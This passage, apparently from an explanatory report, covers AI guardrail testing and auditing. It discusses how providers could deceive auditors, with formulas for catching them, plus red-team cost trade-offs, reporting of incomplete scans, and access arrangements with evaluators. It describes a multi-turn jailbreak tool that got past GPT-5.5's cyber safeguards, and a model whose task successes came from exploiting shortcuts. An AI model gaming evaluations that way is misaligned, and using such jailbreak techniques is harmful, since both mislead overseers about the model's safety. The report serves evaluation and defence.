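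Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, assume that a company answers every query honestly but may change its model after the audit. The new model has to give the same answers to the auditor's queries, because the auditor could repeat them. If the model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers, the gaps of two models that both match the audit can differ by as much as:

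2 − (share of group 1 queried + share of group 2 queried)

The gap can range from −1 to 1, so the largest possible difference is 2. If an auditor queries 10% of each group, the difference can still be as large as 1.8. This limit depends only on how many people the auditor queries in each group, so no way of choosing them can beat random sampling.

Godinot and colleagues also tested four types of model on three datasets, querying 10% of the data each time. More flexible models left more room for manipulation. This room reached almost 2 on two of the datasets, but it was very small for simple models on the larger datasets.

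This is consistent with the earlier result that testers find more failures when they order their attacks well. Attack ordering helps a tester find weaknesses that exist during the test, whereas the proof concerns what a company could change afterwards. The proof covers only classifiers with yes-or-no answers, and it describes the worst case, not what companies actually do.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers a company that gives an auditor false answers. The auditor can check the answers against cases whose correct answers are known. If the company knows what the auditor will accept as plausible, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. But if the known cases are private, the auditor may detect the false answers because too many are wrong.

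A bigger budget for the tester did not always keep a company from hiding unfairness. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tried budgets of 100 to 5,000 queries in four settings. In one, recognising smiles in photographs, the unfairness a company could hide fell towards zero as the budget grew. Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest models make few errors and false answers stand out. In the other three settings, a company could still hide some unfairness when the tester had the largest budget.

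Hiding a small gap takes very few false answers. In an audit of 400 people, split evenly between two groups, changing two answers is enough to hide a gap of one percentage point, according to Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. An auditor can include check questions for which they already know the model's real answer. The chance of catching the company is:

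1 − (1 − q × m ÷ n)^k

Here m is the number of false answers, n is the number of queries, k is the number of check questions and q is the chance that the company fails to recognise a check question. If q is 80% and the company gives two false answers in 400 queries, five check questions have a 2% chance of detecting the deception, and 50 have an 18% chance.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the audit inside a larger pool of queries. The company answers the whole pool and commits to its answers. The auditor then uses a cryptographic method to read a random selection without revealing which ones. Because the company can't know which answers the auditor will read, it has to change extra ones as a margin against an unlucky draw. The larger pool doesn't help by itself, because hiding the same gap still means changing the same share of answers.

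In calculations for three datasets, this often roughly doubled the chance of detection. The chance remained very small where one group made up only 8% of the data, even with 50 check questions. The calculations assume the company gives enough false answers to pass, but fewer might work, so a careful company could face a lower risk of detection.

The method would be expensive for a layered safety system, because a chatbot has to run its rails and main model on every prompt in the pool, whereas labelling a large pool with a small classifier costs little. With a pool of 2,000 prompts and a test of 400, the company would pay for five times as many responses as the tester reads.

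More queries can't always make up for limited access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as auditors and varied their access to the audited model, number of queries and size. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the model's internals when measuring fairness gaps, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in the response to a different input. These experiments used small classifiers, but they suggest that a tester who suspects manipulation should ask to see more of the system before asking for more queries.

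### Cases involving AI companies

No published case appears to show that an AI company slowed its service, suspended accounts or shortened access in order to hide safety failures. There are, however, documented limits on testing and one revealing case from outside AI safety.

That case concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. Carrier Management (2025) reprinted a Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents. Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging its work against scams by searching its public library of advertisements. Its staff identified the most popular search terms, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

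Meta denies that this was misleading, arguing that it removed the ads from its services as well as from the library. The removals were real improvements, like fixes to a published list in the inspection game. But because Meta focused on the searches it expected regulators to make, their results no longer showed how common scams were elsewhere. Without the internal documents, an outsider could not have told this apart from an ordinary clean-up.

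The evidence on AI systems mostly concerns what testers can access. METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, described earlier, was limited to seven questions agreed in advance. The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, according to Goyal and colleagues. Such limits could protect a company from embarrassment, but could also protect trade secrets and security. It would help to know whether OpenAI rejected any of METR's proposed questions, and why.

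Outside testers have also complained of getting days with a model instead of weeks. This could simply be because companies release models more quickly. Comparing the time given to outside testers with the time given to the company's own safety team would help check this. If both got less time, a rushed launch is the more likely explanation.

Account suspensions can limit testing even when they are rare. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reports that the risk of losing an account may deter researchers, because they also need their accounts for other work. Companies' policies are often unclear about what testing they allow. The paper proposes a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith.

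This evidence comes from the experiences of the researchers and their colleagues, not from a count of abandoned tests. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, which doesn't suggest a deliberate effort to stop testing. Attackers could also pose as researchers to use a safe harbour, so companies would need a way to check.

Fear of suspension can also change which systems researchers test. Longpre and colleagues note that researchers like Meta's Llama models partly because they can download and test them without risking an account. A downloaded model doesn't include a hosted service's safeguards, so this testing may leave out the layers that protect most users.

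### When cost is a real protection

Defenders can reply that making each attempt expensive slows real attackers as well as testers. How much each side can spend determines whether this makes users safer or only improves the test results.

Suppose it takes an average of 10,000 attempts to find an attack that works. A tester has $500 and an attacker has $5,000. If each attempt has the same small chance of success, the results are:

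| Price per attempt | Tester's attempts | Chance the tester succeeds | Attacker's attempts | Chance the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 | Over 99% |
| $0.50 | 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 63% |
| $5 | 100 | 1% | 1,000 | 10% |

Each price increase makes users safer. But at $0.50, the tester will probably find nothing even though the attacker will probably succeed. At $5, a clean result is less misleading because the price stops most attackers with this budget. If the attacker had only $50, a clean result would be more reassuring because the tester could make more attempts than the attacker at every price.

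Testers should therefore compare their budget with the budgets of the attackers they worry about. FAR.AI estimated that some models would cost at least $14,000 to jailbreak reliably. A tester who spent $1,000 on one of those models and found nothing would have learned little about what attackers with $20,000 could do.

The cost of finding an attack protects a system less when attackers share what they find. If 100 people use an attack that cost $5,000 to discover, the average cost is $50 per person. Falling AI prices also weaken this protection over time.

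Defenders can also argue that they have their own reasons to look for failures, since a public failure can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. Anthropic's bounty programme and OpenAI's large-scale attacks on its own model are evidence that these companies want to know about failures. But a company may want to find its failures without wanting outsiders to publish them. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, knew about the problem with their engine, and the company hid it from regulators.

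If a company wants only attackers to face the costs and delays, it can give testers free credits, higher rate limits, more time and protection from suspension, while keeping every rail switched on. In the example, 10,000 free attempts would raise the tester's chance of success from 10% at the $0.50 price to at least 63%, without making attacks cheaper for anyone else.

A company's refusal to give testers the limits and access they request is only weak evidence of bad intent. The company may be unable to check who the tester is, or it may worry about its secrets. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary access to extract training data or copy a model. The evidence is stronger if the company gives large customers the limits and access it denies to testers whose identity it has confirmed.

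## Reporting what was tested and what was left out

A low failure rate can mean that a system is strong or that testers skipped tests the system would have failed. Readers can tell which only if testers report both which tests they planned and which they ran. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends reading AI safety evaluations as biologists read a new paper, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims those measurements support.

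### What a report should contain

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state the claim they are testing, the tasks, the system and its safeguards, the methods, the budget, and their checks for misleading results. The budget covers turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost. The list leaves out the order of attacks, the stopping rule, and tests that the evaluator planned but didn't run. All three can change the result of a guardrail test, so a fuller list would be:

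| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Which layers were on, and their settings | Readers credit the rails with results from the main model alone |
| Planned and completed tests in each category | Cuts that fall on one category disappear into the average |
| Generations per prompt | Readers mistake repeats for different prompts |
| Attempt budget and order of attacks | Readers assume that every attack in the library ran |
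| Stopping rule | Readers can't tell how common or varied the failures are |
| Scorer and its error rate | Missed failures count as safe responses |
| Total cost and time, including staff | Readers can't compare the test with a real attacker's effort |
| Each omission and its reason | Readers can't tell a shortage of money from a lack of access |

The first item matters because outside evaluators often test with some safeguards off. OpenAI (2026) explains in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* that some of these tests use lowered safeguards to measure what a model can do. Those results don't describe the product customers use.

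Scoring errors can change a result as much as the choice of tests. In an example from OpenAI's playbook, METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

Even honest testers have reasons to leave the original plan out of a report. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes a hypothetical test planned for ten trials in the hectic weeks before a launch. Technical problems spoil three trials, and the company reports five rather than delay the launch. Seven trials were valid, so a reader who knew the plan would ask what happened to the other two.

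### One scan reported in two ways

Suppose a tester plans the 80,000-request scan described earlier but has only 20.2 hours, enough for about 50,600 requests with all the rails on. The scan and its results are invented. A short report might read:

> We tested the chatbot and all its guardrails with more than 50,000 attacks, including jailbreaks, requests for personal data, hidden instructions and very long prompts. Fewer than 0.5% succeeded.

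Both sentences are true, but they hide the cut. A fuller report of the same scan might read:

> We planned 80,000 requests (16,000 prompts with five generations each) and completed 50,600 (10,120 prompts). All rails were on, with the settings that customers use. The service let us send only one request at a time, and our access ended after 20.2 hours. When we saw that the scan wouldn't finish, we ran random samples of the hidden-instruction prompts and the very long prompts. We dropped the Spanish prompts because few of our users write in Spanish. We never planned to test multi-turn conversations, because our software can't run them. We ran the categories in the order shown in the table. Each prompt got all five generations, even after a failure, and we did not rewrite prompts after a refusal. The scorer, a language model, flagged 266 responses. One of us read them all and confirmed 240 failures,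 which came from 96 prompts. The same person read 1,000 randomly chosen responses that the scorer had passed and found no failures. The scan used 55 million tokens and cost $330. Reading the responses took another 16 hours.

| Category | Planned requests | Completed | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message jailbreaks | 36,000 | 36,000 | 72 | 0.2% |
| Requests for personal data | 8,000 | 8,000 | 16 | 0.2% |
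| Instructions hidden in documents | 12,000 | 4,600 | 92 | 2.0% |
| Very long prompts | 14,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 3.0% |
| Spanish prompts | 10,000 | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 80,000 | 50,600 | 240 | 0.5% |

The table shows that the tester made the cuts in the categories where the system was weakest. Because the tester sampled those prompts at random, a reader can estimate what the full English scan would have found. At the same failure rates, 70,000 requests would have produced about 750 failures, or 1.1%. The cuts therefore lowered the reported failure rate by more than half for the same chatbot. Nobody can estimate the Spanish failure rate from these results.

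The fuller report also shows how far to trust the scorer. Finding no failures in 1,000 passed responses means that up to about 0.3% of all passed responses could still be failures (the 3/n rule), so the scorer could have missed about 150 failures in addition to the 240 it found.

Giving the reason for each omission helps readers see how to fix it. Here the scan was incomplete because of the limit on requests, not a lack of money. Sending two requests at a time would have left enough time to finish it.

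### Why one success rate isn't enough

Allowing more attempts raises the attack success rate much more for some systems than for others. The table shows what share of harmful requests got through two invented systems after each number of attempts.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| System B | 0.4% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 18% |

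A tester who stopped at ten attempts would report a 4% attack success rate for both System A and System B. But System A has a few weak spots that attackers find quickly, and further attempts don't help them. In System B, every attempt has a separate 0.4% chance of success, so an attacker who keeps trying does far better there than against System A. A tester who stopped at five attempts would rank System B as safer.

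Testers should therefore plot the success rate against the budget. METR reviews this approach for measuring what AI agents can do. If the curve is nearly flat, one score at a reasonable budget is enough. If it keeps rising, readers also need to know how much the success rate rises with each increase in budget. METR's review doesn't cover safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to them.

The budget can be measured in attempts, tokens, time or money, and the choice matters when comparing systems with and without guardrails. In the scheduling study, each attempt on GPT-5.2 used about twice as many tokens with LlamaGuard, so a comparison at ten attempts each would give the guarded system about twice the token budget. Reporting one curve by attempts and another by total cost avoids this problem. METR recommends counting all costs, which in a guardrail test would include the scorer and staff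 time.

When a crash or suspended account ends an attack early, the tester should not count the request as having survived the full budget of attempts. Suppose none of 100 requests gets through in the first three attempts, and then an account suspension ends testing on 20 of them. If 8 of the other 80 get through by the tenth attempt, dividing by 100 gives a success rate of 8%. The better estimate is 8 out of 80, or 10%, as long as the suspension was unrelated to how vulnerable those 20 requests were. Medical researchers make a similar correction for patients who leave a trial early.

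Curves for human testers need more care, because people plan around how many attempts they have. Someone with 50 attempts might spend the first ten learning how the system refuses, while someone with only ten would attack at once. METR similarly notes that an agent's results partway through a long run may differ from its results in a run planned to be short. Evaluators who want to know what testers can achieve in ten attempts should give some of them only ten.

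### Telling a strong defence from a short test

If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the result is a lower bound. OpenAI's playbook recommends reporting it as a lower bound when a model's score is still improving at the largest budget tested. In the AI Security Institute's cyber tests, scores were still improving at 100 million tokens. For System B at ten attempts, a tester should report that at least 4% of requests can get through, not that 96% are safe.

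A flat curve is better evidence, but it can also mislead. In the scheduling study, the curve for the fixed order against LlamaGuard flattened before the tester reached the most effective attack. Readers can spot this if a report gives the order of attacks.

Running the same attacks with the rails off shows whether the attacks were effective. If 20% succeed without rails and 19% with them, the rails made almost no difference. If none succeed without rails, the test can't show whether the rails work.

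The tester can also give some requests a much larger budget, for example by choosing 60 at random from those that survived ten attempts and allowing 100 attempts on each. If none of the 60 gets through, the same 3/n rule suggests that at most about 5% of the surviving requests would get through with those attacks at the larger budget. If six get through, the original test ended too early.

None of these checks helps if the tester uses weaker methods than real attackers would. OpenAI says that UK AISI's expert testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool for attacking GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The tool kept a working jailbreak in place across several turns and reapplied it after the system blocked a message. It drew out forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI supplied. A tester who only typed prompts by hand could have seen a flat curve and still missed this attack.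 OpenAI says that simpler tests support only a narrower claim, about resistance to simpler prompts.

### Rules and commitments on testing resources

Testers can report their limits accurately and still have too little time or computing power. The companies they test set some of those limits, and the rules on what companies must provide are still loose.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives these companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. Signatories agree to give evaluation teams adequate time, staff and computing power, and to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. People can disagree about what counts as "adequate", which is another reason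 for testers to record what they left out because they lacked these resources.

The Code requires signatories to assess whether their own safety measures work, as well as assessing the model itself. But its commitments are for companies that provide models. A business that adds its own guardrails to another company's model, as in the ABC bot example, generally falls outside them, so the Code doesn't require anyone to fund tests of those guardrails.

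OpenAI's playbook isn't binding. It consists mostly of recommendations to evaluators, which OpenAI hopes will inform future standards. OpenAI says it is giving evaluators guidance on getting the strongest performance from its models, along with records of the models' reasoning where evaluators need them, but it doesn't promise a set amount of time or computing power. The playbook covers tests of safeguards as well as models, and OpenAI asks evaluators to say which safeguards they tested.

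Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The company had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. 凤凰网's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives some of the terms. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic doesn't pay METR and can't veto publication, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information.

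These commitments are voluntary. They cover Anthropic's safety practices as well as its models, so METR could examine the safety layers around Claude. But the announcement describes risk assessments in general rather than a programme of guardrail tests.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a separate agreement that explicitly includes testing model safeguards in the consulting firm Accenture's work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, but the money is for building evaluation capacity in general, so the figure doesn't show how many tests of Claude's safeguards Accenture will run.

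Anthropic will also pay Accenture to evaluate it, which gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. A paid evaluator should therefore report who paid and who decided which tests to drop.

### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that letting evaluators in, as these commitments do, doesn't guarantee useful results. An evaluator with a desk at the company and full access to its tools may still run too few tests, choose the wrong ones or be unable to publish the results.

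For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the evidence were unsure how to interpret much of it.

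However, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If a company won't let a guardrail tester publish details of a successful attack, the tester could similarly report the attack's category, the number of attempts and the reason for withholding the rest.

A short note on access also helps readers judge a smaller review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that they relied only on Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight, so readers can tell that it was not an independent test of Claude. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review.

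Cotra argues that good access can't make up for unclear claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she points out that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could verify, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish their evidence. Guardrail tests can support claims that are easier to check, such as "fewer than 1% of these attacks succeed within ten attempts". Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stresses expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

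The case for access is still strong, because some failures can't be seen from outside. Apollo Research argues that external testing needs employee-level access, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where a model runs. This doesn't contradict Brookings, since access can be necessary without being enough. An outside tester using a chat window would miss a gap like the unmonitored programming interface mentioned earlier. An evaluator inside the company could find it with almost no effort by reading the configuration, but would still have to test the interface to learn how much harm gets through.
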